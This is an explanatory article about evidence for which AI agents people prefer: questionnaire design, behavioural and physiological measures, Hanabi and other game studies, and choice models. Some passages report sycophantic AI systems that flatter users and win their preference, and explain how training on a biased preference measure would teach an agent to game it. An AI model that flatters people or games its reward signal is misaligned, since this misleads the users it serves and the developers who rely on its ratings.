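# Questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signals as evidence of which AI agents people prefer

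## What counts as evidence that people prefer an agent

An AI agent is a program that takes actions towards a goal, such as playing a hand of cards, booking a flight, answering a message, or writing and running code. Developers usually have several versions of an agent and want to know which one people would rather work with. The common method is to let people try the agents and then give them a questionnaire. Researchers can also watch what people do with the agents or record signals from people's bodies. These three kinds of evidence do not always agree.

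Suppose a woman plays a card game with two AI partners, Red and Blue, and afterwards rates Red higher for teamwork in a questionnaire. Over the next month she can play with either at home, and most evenings she chooses Blue. Several things could explain this. She may have rated Red generously because the researcher seemed proud of it. Blue may load faster. She may have liked Red better in the laboratory and changed her mind by the second week. Or she may think Red is the better teammate but still prefer to play with Blue.

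*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to the questionnaire half of this story. In it, 241 people played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and can help each other only through a few permitted hints. Each person played four games with one bot and four with another, without knowing which bots they were, and rated each bot on eight statements about qualities such as teamwork and predictability. They then answered seven questions comparing the two bots directly, including which they preferred playing with, which they trusted more, which was the better player and which was easier to work with. The experiment ended there, so it has no counterpart to the month at home.

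### Preferences, stated and revealed

Agent behaviour means anything an agent does that a person can notice or feel the effects of, such as its moves, its wording, its speed, its mistakes, and whether it asks before acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to a person, who may prefer the weaker of two players. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, so a score of six out of seven for one agent does not show a preference unless the other agent is scored too. Researchers also cannot treat scoring and comparing as interchangeable, because, as *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out, people judge the same object differently when they compare it with an alternative than when they score it alone.

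A stated preference is one a person expresses in words or ratings, when the answer has no consequences for them. A revealed preference is one a researcher infers from a choice whose consequences the person experienced. The woman's marks for Red are a stated preference, and a researcher could infer a revealed preference from her evenings with Blue.

What people write about their preferences can be less informative than their choices, even when both affect their pay. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 participants choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. An agent that saw only the past choices correctly predicted 74% of each person's later choices, while an agent that saw only the instructions predicted 71%. Carelessness is a poor explanation of the gap, since both the choices and the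 instructions could affect participants' bonuses. Ellis and Huang attribute it mostly to the difficulty of putting one's tastes into a prompt. But the gap is small, and about a quarter of the participants conveyed their preferences better in writing. The study also measured preferences for lotteries, not for agents.

People may have even more trouble reporting their reasons accurately. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting AI help with writing, but urgency had almost no relation to when they chose that help. Effort correlated with their choices at about 0.6. Users gave urgency and effort nearly the same average rank (2.06 and 2.18), so the weak relation between urgency and choice matters more than the reversed order.

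### Three families of measure

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews how researchers measure people's trust in automated systems, and sorts the methods into self-report, behavioural and physiological measures. Its tables list sixteen kinds of self-report measure, nine behavioural and four physiological. The review covers work up to June 2020, before the current generation of AI, but *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) still uses the same three categories. These categories can also be applied to measures of preference with little change.

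| Family | What it records | Examples | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What a person says about their own experience or preference | Rating an agent's teamwork; naming the better of two agents | Faulty memory; the wish to please the researcher |
| Behavioural measure | What a person did with an agent | Following its advice; handing it a task; taking back control | Workload; how risky the task is |
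| Physiological measure | Activity of the body or brain | Skin conductance, which rises with sweating; gaze; electrical brain activity | Stress or mental effort from any source |

Most self-report measures consist of Likert items, statements that people rate on a fixed scale, usually of five or seven points. Partner choice, in which people decide whether to continue with an agent or do without it, is the behavioural measure closest to preference.

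One study can use more than one kind of evidence. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) measured trust with questions, such as how much the participant trusted the AI system, and with an investment game. Each player received 100 points, convertible into money, and decided how many to send to the AI, which was the behavioural measure. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to give back. A cautious player might send little to anyone, so the points sent reflect attitudes to risk as well as trust in this particular AI.

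Kohn and colleagues add that different types of measure often capture different stages of one process. Questionnaires mostly measure a person's opinion of the system and their attitude towards it. Behaviour shows the risk they then take with it, which also depends on the situation. A rating and a behavioural record can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

### What preference is not

Task performance is the measure most likely to be mistaken for preference, because developers already collect it. In the Hanabi experiment, the score that a person and a bot reached together had a correlation of only 0.35 with the person's teamwork rating, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two have in common, about 12%. Without a bot that moved at random and lost badly, the correlation fell to 0.20, or 4%. People also gave low ratings to the two bots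 that did best with unfamiliar AI partners. These results are more striking because Hanabi allows so little communication that players have few grounds other than performance for judging a partner.

Trust and reliance are distinct from preference and from each other. Trust is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, while reliance is acting on that party's advice or leaving work to it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws this distinction for AI advisors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between questionnaire scores for trust and the tendency to follow an AI's recommendations, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in following advice unexplained. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) distrusted AI answers, citing made-up facts and weak mathematics,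 but still relied on them heavily, partly because AI was socially easier to turn to than a human expert. According to Kohn and colleagues, people also rely on systems they distrust because they are busy.

Benefit to the person is the hardest of the four to separate from preference, because people generally choose what they think is good for them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with three AI systems, a sycophantic one that told them what they wanted to hear, a neutral one and a challenging one. They then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic system was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

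People can prefer an agent that serves them less well even when money is at stake. Ellis and Huang asked participants to choose which agent should play lotteries for them, one given their past choices or one given their written instructions. Participants picked the agent that matched them better no more often than chance. They mostly chose the agent they believed was better, but those beliefs were often wrong.

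### A model of measurement

A simple equation helps in sorting out these disagreements. Let *P* be how much more a person likes Blue than Red, so that a negative *P* means they like Red more. Nobody can observe *P* directly. What a researcher gets is a measurement *M*:

*M* = *wP* + *b* + *e*

The weight *w* is how strongly the measure responds to preference. If *w* is close to zero, the measure mostly reflects something other than preference. The bias *b* pushes readings in the same direction every time. The random error *e* differs from one reading to the next and averages to zero. In the woman's questionnaire, *b* might be politeness towards the researcher, which favours Red. In her month at home, it might be Blue's faster loading. Her mood on a given evening is part of *e*.

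Recruiting more people reduces random error but doesn't remove the effect of the order in which they meet the agents. Suppose everyone prefers Red by 0.2 points on the rating scale, so *P* is −0.2, but everyone meets Blue last, which adds 0.5 points to Blue's advantage. Set *w* to 1, and let the random error have a standard deviation (its typical size) of 1.5 points. The average measurement will settle around +0.3, in favour of Blue. The random error in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, from 0.3 points with 25 participants to 0.03 with 2,500. With 25 participants, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.6 points, and a careful researcher would report no clear winner. With 2,500, it is about ±0.06, and the same researcher would confidently report that people prefer Blue.

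Adding 2,475 participants did not reduce the 0.5. Only a change of design can do that, such as having half the participants meet Blue first.

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and it is low when *e* is large. Low reliability also makes two measures look less related than they are, which statisticians can partly correct. Validity is how far a measure captures what it is meant to capture, and it requires a sizeable *w* and a small *b*. A measure can be highly reliable and still invalid, because the same bias can affect the result every time.

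Researchers can't observe *P* directly, so they have to detect bias indirectly. Kohn and colleagues recommend checking a behavioural measure against a questionnaire that earlier studies have validated. Agreement between measures that should agree is called convergent validity. This check is most useful when the two measures have different weaknesses. Politeness probably biases people's answers to two questionnaires from the same researcher in the same way, so the results will agree partly for that reason.

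The equation also treats *P* as fixed, but it may change over time. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked with an AI daily for 28 days, and the researchers assigned some of them to personal topics. After adjusting for initial preferences, this group's odds of preferring AI for discussing personal matters at the end were about three times those of people assigned to other topics. A rating from the first day and a usage record from the fourth week could therefore disagree and both be accurate.

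### From comparing agents to training them

Developers use these measurements to compare finished agents, where a biased measure will sometimes lead them to choose the worse one, and also to train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good ones, and gradually shifts towards whatever earns more reward. Having people judge the agent throughout training is rarely practical, so developers need a measure that predicts those judgments.

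Siu and colleagues looked for stand-ins of this kind. Some bots occasionally discarded a card they knew to be playable. With the random bot excluded, each additional percentage point of such discards was associated with a drop of 9 points on a teamwork questionnaire scored from 0 to 35. They suggest that figures like this could help set the weights in a reward. But the seven remaining bots made this mistake between 0% and 0.5% of the time, so a full percentage point is well outside the range the players encountered, and bots that differ in this habit also differ in others. A developer who used the figure in a reward would be relying on an extrapolation from a correlation with questionnaire scores.

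Training also changes the effect of bias. The bias *b* is fixed when agents are only being compared, but an agent rewarded for *M* gains as much from raising *b* as from raising *wP*, and *b* may be easier to raise. If raters give confident wording more credit than they would on reflection, training will make the agent's wording more confident. The sycophantic system raises a different problem. Its measure may be quite accurate, because people did want to go on talking to it, so a better measure of preference would only train the agent to be sycophantic more efficiently.

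### Whether choices define a preference

All of this assumes that people's choices reflect a preference and are evidence of it. Economists and philosophers have argued about that assumption since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer behaviour on observable choices alone. On the strong reading of his proposal, "she prefers Blue" simply means that she chooses Blue when she could have Red. The woman's questionnaire would then have no bearing on what she prefers. It is doubtful that Samuelson himself held so strong a view. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) argues that from about mid-1938 Samuelson accepted preference rankings as the basis of choice theory.

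In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) argued that we cannot tell whether a set of choices is even consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket but takes an apple when there is also an orange. Judged by her choices alone, she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. Her choices make sense once we know that she is too polite to take the last piece of fruit.

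The philosopher Daniel Hausman went further in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), where he called the notion of revealed preference unclear and recommended dropping it. A central objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, repeats the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he believes it is avocado cream. His choice doesn't show that he likes wasabi by the spoonful. Similarly, the woman may open Blue every evening because she thinks the developer has withdrawn Red. Beck also presents the objection that if her preference for Blue is nothing more than her choosing Blue, it cannot explain why she chooses it.

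The behavioural view still has defenders. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) concedes that a researcher needs some access to the mind, but only to describe the options as the person sees them. Sam, for example, chose what he took to be avocado. If the option is described that way, his preference can still be a pattern in his choices.

The evidential view is more useful for research on agents. Developers want to know what people would choose if Red loaded as fast as Blue, or if a third agent came along, so they have to separate how much people like an agent from the circumstances in which they chose it. They cannot do this from behaviour alone. *Recognising the importance of preference change* cites a formal proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that an observer cannot learn both what someone prefers and how rational they are without making assumptions about one or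 the other. Thoma and her critics still agree on the practical point that a researcher has to find out what the woman believed her options were before inferring a preference from a month of games with Blue.

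## Writing and scoring the questionnaire

Asking the woman is the simplest way to learn what she thinks of Red and Blue and what she believed her options were. A questionnaire puts the same questions to everyone in a study, so a researcher can count and compare the answers. How useful the answers are depends on the format, length, wording and timing the researcher chooses beforehand.

### Rating agents separately or comparing them

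A researcher can ask people to rate each agent on its own or to compare two agents directly. Separate ratings show how good or bad each agent seemed. If the woman gives Red a 2 and Blue a 3 out of 7, the developer learns that she cares for neither, whereas a direct comparison would have shown only that she prefers Blue. Researchers can also use separate ratings to compare agents when no participant has met all of them.

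A direct comparison is closer to what preference means, since preferences are comparative. It can also separate two agents when a generous rater would give both a 7. In their 2025 Hanabi experiment, Siu and colleagues used a seven-point scale from "Definitely the first bot" to "Definitely the second bot", which records how strong a preference is and lets people say they have none. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, used a forced choice between two agents. A forced choice brings out weak leanings, but indifferent people have to pick at random, which adds random error.

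Both studies also collected separate ratings, which is usually worth the extra few minutes. The comparison shows which agent people prefer, and the ratings help explain why. Mayer and colleagues put the rating forms for the two agents side by side on the screen, so even their separate ratings were partly comparative.

### One item or several

One direct question is often enough to measure overall preference. Trust and teamwork are harder to capture in a single statement because they have several parts. Averaging several items also reduces random error, because errors from ambiguous words or lapses of attention partly cancel. Averaging does not remove any bias that the items share.

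*The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes et al., 2025) provides evidence on what a researcher loses by asking only one question about each quality. The questionnaire has a long version, with three to six items for each quality, and a short version with one. Scores from the two versions had an average correlation of 0.81, which is somewhat inflated because the long version includes every item in the short one. The short version was also cruder, with about 29% of its scores at one end of the scale, compared with 8.5% in the long version.

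Fitrianie and colleagues also calculated how many participants a study needs to detect a medium-sized difference between two agents when different people rate each one. For the qualities on which agents are hardest to tell apart, a study needs 116 people per agent with the long version and 154 with the short one. Asking one question instead of several therefore saves each participant time but requires about a third more participants.

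### Ready-made or new scales

A ready-made scale comes with evidence about how well it works, and it lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones. Many researchers still write their own. Fitrianie and colleagues reviewed papers from a conference on virtual agents from 2013 to 2018 and found 89 questionnaires in 81 studies. Of the questionnaires, 76% appeared in only one paper.

More than 120 researchers contributed over several years to the ASAQ, to give the field a common questionnaire for chatbots, virtual characters, social robots and other agents that interact with people socially. They first grouped the qualities that earlier studies had measured into 19 constructs, such as trust, usability, enjoyability and coherence. Some constructs have several parts, so the questionnaire produces 24 scores. Experts then proposed 431 statements, and other experts judged which quality each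 one measured. After this check and two rounds of testing, with 192 and 532 participants, 90 statements remained. A further 534 people then rated a new set of agents, and their answers grouped together as the researchers expected.

The ASAQ also comes with scores for 29 agents, including Siri, the toy Furby, a pet dog and Samantha, the AI in the film *Her*. Developers can use these scores to interpret a result. For example, an average usability score of 1.92 on a scale from −3 to 3 is hard to interpret without knowing that it is higher than at least 80% of the comparison set.

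The ASAQ has two weaknesses as a measure of preference. The participants in these tests watched 30-second videos of someone else with an agent, so the comparison scores may not apply to people who have used an agent themselves. The overall ASAQ score is also a poor guide to preference because it is the sum of all 24 scores, so a human-like appearance counts as much as trust. A text-only assistant would score lower for having no face, even if everyone preferred it. The scores for likeability, enjoyability, acceptance and attitude are better guides to which agent people prefer. Fitrianie and colleagues recommend that most researchers use the long version for the qualities they care about and the short version for the rest.

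Sometimes no existing scale fits the task. In Hanabi, for example, it matters a great deal whether a bot understands a player's intentions, but its appearance doesn't matter at all. Researchers who write new items have to test them, as Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) did in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. They took eight characteristics of a good partner in joint work from an existing theory, such as making one's intentions clear, and turned them into 15 statements. In their first test, 94 students played Hanabi with a human, a bot that follows rules derived from human play, and a bot that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. The students rated each partner and reported how confident they were in answering each statement.

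Attig and colleagues dropped one statement. For two of the three partners, its correlation with the rest of the scale was only about 0.3, and the students were less sure how to answer it than any other. Average ratings, from 1 to 6, were about 4.1 for the human, 3.7 for the rule-based bot and 2.4 for the learned bot, so the scale could distinguish between partners. The students knew by then which partner had been human, and this may explain some of the small gap between the human and the rule-based bot. It can't explain the large gap between the two bots, because the students knew that both were artificial.

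### From items to a score

To score a scale, a researcher turns each answer into a number, reverses the negatively worded items, and averages or adds the results. Suppose the woman answers three items about trust, on a scale from −3 to 3. She gives 2 and 1 to two positive statements and −3 to "I do not trust the agent". Reversing the last answer changes it to 3, so her trust score is (2 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 2. A researcher who forgot to reverse it would get 0 and conclude that she had no opinion.

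Averages and totals rank people the same way if everyone answers every item, but an average is easier to read because it stays on the original scale. Researchers should also report exactly how they coded the answers. In the 2025 Hanabi experiment, Siu and colleagues added six seven-point items into a teamwork rating and gave its range as 0 to 35. The range would be 0 to 36 if each item were scored from 0 to 6, or 6 to 42 if each were scored from 1 to 7, so the coding is unclear.

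Adding items together makes sense only if they measure the same thing. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, meaning how closely the answers to different items agree. If a scale has *k* items and the average correlation between pairs of them is *r*, then in its standardised form:

*α* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.7 as acceptable and 0.9 as excellent. The ASAQ's scales range from 0.60 to 0.86. The 14 items that Attig and colleagues kept have a higher average alpha, 0.93, partly because they form a longer scale. By the formula, an alpha of 0.93 with 14 items corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.49. Three items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.74.

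Some scales have a low alpha for reasons other than their length. Attig and colleagues also wrote a scale on the feeling of being a team, and three of its items concern the person's own contribution. In one condition, the alpha for those three was 0.37, which corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.16. One possible reason is that the students' answers to items about supporting the partner tended to separate from their answers to items about putting the shared goal first, so a single score may mix two different things. McDonald's omega, which allows some items to reflect the underlying quality more strongly than others, was still only 0.42.

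A high Cronbach's alpha is weaker evidence of a good questionnaire than it looks, because it shows only that people's answers to the items rise and fall together within one sitting. It doesn't show whether someone would answer the same way next week. Fourteen rewordings of a single sentence would have a very high alpha, and so would fourteen items that all measured politeness rather than preference.

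### After each round or at the end

People remember a round best just after playing it, and asking after every round shows whether their opinions change. But frequent questions interrupt the task, tire people, and may make them watch for the qualities they know they will have to rate. Asking once at the end avoids these problems, but by then people may not remember the first agent well. Either way, people can compare the two agents directly only after they have met both.

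Studies differ in when they ask participants for their opinions. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, by Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), asked for ratings after every game and for comparisons at the end. In 2025 they asked for ratings only after each set of four games. Mayer and colleagues waited until participants had played with both agents.

The 2025 Hanabi experiment also let people react during play by pressing a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable" whenever they liked. The researchers deliberately did not define a questionable move. Of the presses after the bot played a card, 43% followed a play that was certain to fail given the bot's information. Of the presses after a discard, 13% followed the discard of a card that was certain to be playable given the bot's information. In games between bots, each of these mistakes made up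 about 1% of moves or fewer for every bot except the random one, so people seem to have pressed the button in response to them. The button therefore helped to identify specific moves that people disliked, which a rating at the end of a session can't do. But most of the presses after discards were about something else, and the button gave people no way to give their reasons.

### Ratings and points in Hanabi

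The 2021 experiment compared SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules, with Other-Play, which was trained by reinforcement learning to play with unfamiliar partners. The researchers expected people to prefer Other-Play. Each of the 29 participants played three games with each bot. Scores did not differ significantly between the bots, although a study this small could easily miss a real difference. In the direct comparisons, participants favoured SmartBot on every question except the one about mental workload. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more and thought it was the better player.

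Some participants preferred SmartBot despite scoring far worse with it. Three participants reached 24 of the 25 possible points in a game with Other-Play. Over three games, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed.

In the larger 2025 experiment, which tested eight kinds of bot, some of the highest teamwork ratings went to learned bots trained with off-belief learning, which discourages private conventions that a stranger could not follow. The 2021 result had seemed to suggest that people prefer rule-based bots to learned ones. People's dislike of Other-Play was therefore a reaction to one way of training a bot, and it doesn't extend to learned bots in general.

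Even that dislike was less clear in 2025, when Other-Play and SmartBot received similar teamwork ratings. This may be because the two groups of players differed in experience. In 2021, 19 of the 29 participants rated their own experience above 5 out of 7, and the dislike of Other-Play came mainly from experienced players. The 2025 group included many complete beginners.

In the 2025 experiment, the correlation between game score and teamwork rating was 0.35 with the random bot and 0.20 without it. The lower figure is the better guide for a developer choosing among competent agents. The random bot had very low scores and ratings, so including it widens the range of both measures and makes them look more closely related. The relation is weak even though participants earned an extra dollar for each point in their average score.

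Random error can explain only part of why the correlation is weak. A person's score depends on the cards dealt, and ratings are noisy too. If both measures had a reliability of 0.7, the standard correction would be to divide the observed correlation of 0.20 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is 0.7. The corrected correlation would be about 0.29, so score and rating would still share only about 8% of their variance.

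### Turning choices into a model

Direct comparisons need a different kind of scoring. The Bradley-Terry model gives each agent a utility, a number that represents how attractive it is, and assumes that the difference between two utilities determines how often people choose one agent over the other. If *p* is the chance that someone chooses Blue over Red, then:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *U*(Blue) − *U*(Red)

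The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing Blue to the chance of choosing Red. It is zero when people choose each agent half the time.

Mayer and colleagues applied this model to a game in which a person and an AI agent each steer a marker around a circular field and catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. Their goal is a high team score. The researchers built five agents from the same planning program:

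| Agent | How it treats the human player |
|---|---|
| Ignorant | Goes after the most valuable targets, whatever the person is doing |
| Omit | Leaves alone the targets the person is about to catch |
| Divide | Does the same, and stays in the half of the field away from the person |
| Delay | Does the same as Omit, but pauses between targets for about as long as the person does |
| Bottom-Feeder | Does the same as Omit, but takes the least valuable targets first |

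Each of the 287 participants met two of the five agents, once with at most five targets on the field and once with at most fifteen. In the five-target games, people who met both Bottom-Feeder and Delay chose Bottom-Feeder 67% of the time. Bottom-Feeder's log-odds advantage is therefore log(0.67 / 0.33), or about 0.71.

Log-odds are useful because they can be added. In the same games, people chose Delay over Divide 62% of the time, a log-odds advantage of about 0.49. Adding this to Bottom-Feeder's advantage of 0.71 over Delay gives it a predicted advantage of 1.20 over Divide, which means people should choose it 77% of the time. They actually chose it 61% of the time, but each pair of agents had only about 29 participants, so the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, and the prediction falls within it. Fitting the model to all the pairs at once makes better use of such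 small groups.

The model can also help explain why people choose one agent over another. Researchers replace the utilities with measured features of the agents, such as points scored or ratings received, and the model becomes a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*d*₁ + *β*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is Blue's value on one feature minus Red's, and each *β* is the weight given to that difference. The constant *β*₀ accounts for any general advantage of the agent that people met first. Suppose the weight for a teamwork item is 0.5 per point, and the woman rates Blue two points higher than Red on it. Her log-odds of choosing Blue rise by 1. If the agents are otherwise equal, her chance of choosing Blue rises from 50% to 73%.

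### What predicted people's choices

People chose the Ignorant agent over the agents it was paired with only 20% of the time in the five-target games and 23% in the fifteen-target games. Yet it earned the highest team score in the five-target games, and no agent reliably beat it in the fifteen-target games. People most often chose Bottom-Feeder with five targets (67%) and Divide with fifteen (68%), with Omit close behind in both (65% and 62%).

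In Mayer and colleagues' regression on the game statistics, the gap between the person's and the agent's scores predicted choices better than either player's points did. People tended to prefer the agent whose score was closer to their own, and they minded scoring below the agent more than scoring above it. In the five-target games, people also avoided agents that caught targets the person was already chasing.

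The evidence that unequal scores matter is stronger than the evidence that players' own points don't. Mayer and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well models with and without a given feature fit the data. For the score gap, the Bayes factor was 272 in the fifteen-target games, which is strong evidence that the gap helps to predict choices, and 7 in the five-target games, which is moderate evidence. For the players' own points, the factors were all between 0.7 and 1.5, which is very weak evidence either way. The score gap is also calculated from the two players' scores, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

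The ratings predicted choices much better than the game statistics did. Mayer and colleagues fitted the regression to 90% of the choices and tested it on the remaining 10%, repeating this until they had tested every choice. The game statistics predicted 62% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The ratings predicted 84% in the five-target games and 81% in the fifteen-target games. Some of this advantage comes from the design, because people made their choice just after filling in the ratings and may have wanted their answers to be consistent. The choice also had no consequences for them, so it was a stated preference, like the ratings.

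### When ratings and scores disagree

Developers can reasonably treat a rating that departs from the task score as a mistake only when the statement being rated is about performance. If the woman agrees that "The bot is playing well" while Red is throwing away winning cards, the score is good evidence that she is wrong. But it can't show that she is wrong to prefer playing with Red, because she may want something other than points, such as understanding her partner's moves or feeling that she is contributing.

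The task score can also be a poor measure of how well an agent works with people. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) studied teams of humans and AI agents in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup. In some kitchens one player can do all the work, so a team can score well even if the agent is unhelpful. The researchers counted how often one player's action made the other's possible, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up and cooks it. Agents with high scores often cooperated very little by this measure. A person who gave such an agent a low rating for teamwork would be reporting a lack of cooperation that the task score doesn't measure.

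Biswas and colleagues are also sceptical of questionnaires, arguing that they give only limited insight into how a team works together. This criticism is fair when researchers want to know who did what, because a record of the game can show that more accurately than a player's memory. It is less relevant to preference, which depends on how the person experienced the game.

### What questionnaires do well

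Questionnaires are cheap to run. Mayer and colleagues paid 300 people recruited online $5 each, about $1,500 in total, for a 25-minute session and got complete answers from 287 of them. Adding another question takes a few seconds of each person's time, whereas adding a behavioural measure may require a new task.

Rating questions can also cover many possible reasons for a preference, including ones people wouldn't think to mention. When Mayer and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices in their own words, most wrote about teamwork. They rarely mentioned how easy or fun an agent was to play with, or whether its style resembled their own. Yet in the fifteen-target games, ratings of those three qualities all helped predict which agent people chose, and fun was the strongest predictor of all. Open questions are still useful for finding reasons the researcher didn't anticipate.

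Some experiences leave no clear trace in behaviour. One of Mayer and colleagues' participants liked an agent because it kept its distance and so didn't make them feel crowded or pressured. A record of the game would show the distance but not the participant's relief. Behaviour can also mislead. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, some people found Other-Play less mentally demanding than SmartBot, which could be mistaken for an advantage. Their comments showed they were often frustrated with Other-Play and had stopped trying to work with it.

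## How questionnaire answers can mislead

To rate Red on a form, the woman plays the games, remembers some of what happened, forms a judgement from what she remembers, and decides which number to mark. Each step can add random error or bias, so her rating may not match her experience of Red.

### Remembering the games

After four games with Red, the woman will have forgotten most of its moves. Forgetting adds random error, because different people happen to remember different moves. It can also add bias, because some parts of an experience are easier to remember than others. People tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and by how it ended, which psychologists call the peak-end rule.

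The best-known evidence comes from a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. Participants held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds as the water warmed slightly. Given the choice, about two thirds of the 32 participants chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it added 30 seconds of discomfort.

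The same habit could reverse a comparison of agents. Suppose the woman's enjoyment, out of 10, is 7, 7, 7 and 3 in four games with Red, and 4, 4, 4 and 8 in four games with Blue. Red has the higher average, 6 to 5. But if she remembers only the best game and the last game with each bot, Red averages 5 and Blue averages 8.

A researcher can look for this error by collecting a rating after every game and checking whether the final rating follows their average or mostly the last one. Asking promptly or including a short replay before the final questions should reduce the error. Sometimes, though, the remembered experience is the right one to measure. Kahneman's participants acted on their memories when they chose which trial to repeat, and the woman will probably do the same when she decides which bot to open next week.

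### Explaining a choice

The woman could remember the games perfectly and still not know why she prefers one bot. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Instead, they cited supposed differences between the stockings.

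Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements and explain them with a plausible theory instead. The reason someone gives is correct when that theory happens to be correct. If the woman prefers Blue because it is the better partner, she will probably say so, but she may give the same reason if she prefers it because its cards appear half a second sooner.

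Something similar may happen when people judge AI systems. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked with four AI language models without being told which was which. Participants first picked the best of four replies to the same message. The odds that they picked a reply were about 1.6 times as high for every extra 100 characters it contained. When they later rated whole conversations, they also gave higher marks to models that flattered them or avoided disagreeing with them, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The preference for longer replies may have been partly justified, since longer replies can hold more information. But a researcher who asked only about accuracy and helpfulness would not have discovered the influence of either length or flattery and agreement.

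People also find it hard to report how much each consideration influenced their choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each. The researchers estimated from these choices how much each fact mattered, and asked the people who finished all five sessions to score each fact's importance. The scores were furthest from the estimates for people whose choices were most consistent. These people relied on few facts but reported that more facts mattered.

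A researcher can avoid this problem by estimating the weights from people's choices, as Mayer and colleagues did with their regression, instead of asking people for them. If the researcher suspects one cause, varying that cause alone is better still. For example, slowing Blue down for a random half of the participants would show how much speed matters, whatever they say about it.

### Swapped choices

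Wu tested people's knowledge of their own choices more directly, using a method that psychologists first tried with photographs of faces. Each of 50 annotators compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. They then explained half of their choices on a page that was supposed to show only the response they had picked. For four of the 20 pairs, Wu secretly showed the rejected response instead and labelled it as the annotator's choice. The annotators objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials and let the other 91% pass, a failure that psychologists call choice blindness.

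One annotator picked an answer about how the planet Venus, the morning star, came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The annotator praised this second answer for being specific and accurate.

The experiment does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. The annotators chose with both responses in view, before any swap took place. Their failure to notice the swap shows that they remembered the choice poorly or had little insight into their reasons for it. Someone who forgets by Friday which of two soups she ordered on Monday may still have preferred the one she ordered.

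The written explanations also suggest that many choices had a basis. In 69 of the 200 swapped trials, the explanation matched the response the annotator had picked. In 42 it matched the swapped response, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. So when the annotator didn't object and the explanation was specific enough to match one response, it matched the real choice 62% of the time. Some of these matches may be accidental, because both responses in a pair answered the same question. Some people also noticed the swap without objecting, as nine annotators who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

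Wu argues that undetected errors of this kind threaten the data that developers use to train AI systems. To estimate the damage, Wu deliberately reversed some of the labels in data used to train reward models, which are programs that learn to predict which response people prefer. Reversing between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the margin by which the models favoured the better response. This indicates how much harm wrong labels would do, but the experiment with people does not measure how many labels are wrong, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the responses and the annotator's original click goes into the data.

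Another figure from the study raises more doubt about the labels themselves. The annotators agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the pairs were probably close calls. Even so, two people can disagree because their tastes differ, so this figure doesn't show that either of them chose at random.

The experiment casts most doubt on the explanations people give after they have chosen. In about a fifth of the swapped trials, annotators cited details of a response they had rejected to defend it. Researchers who want to know people's reasons should keep both alternatives on the screen and ask people to point to the sentence or move that decided their choice. They can also include a few swaps to test how far to trust the explanations, and tell participants about them afterwards.

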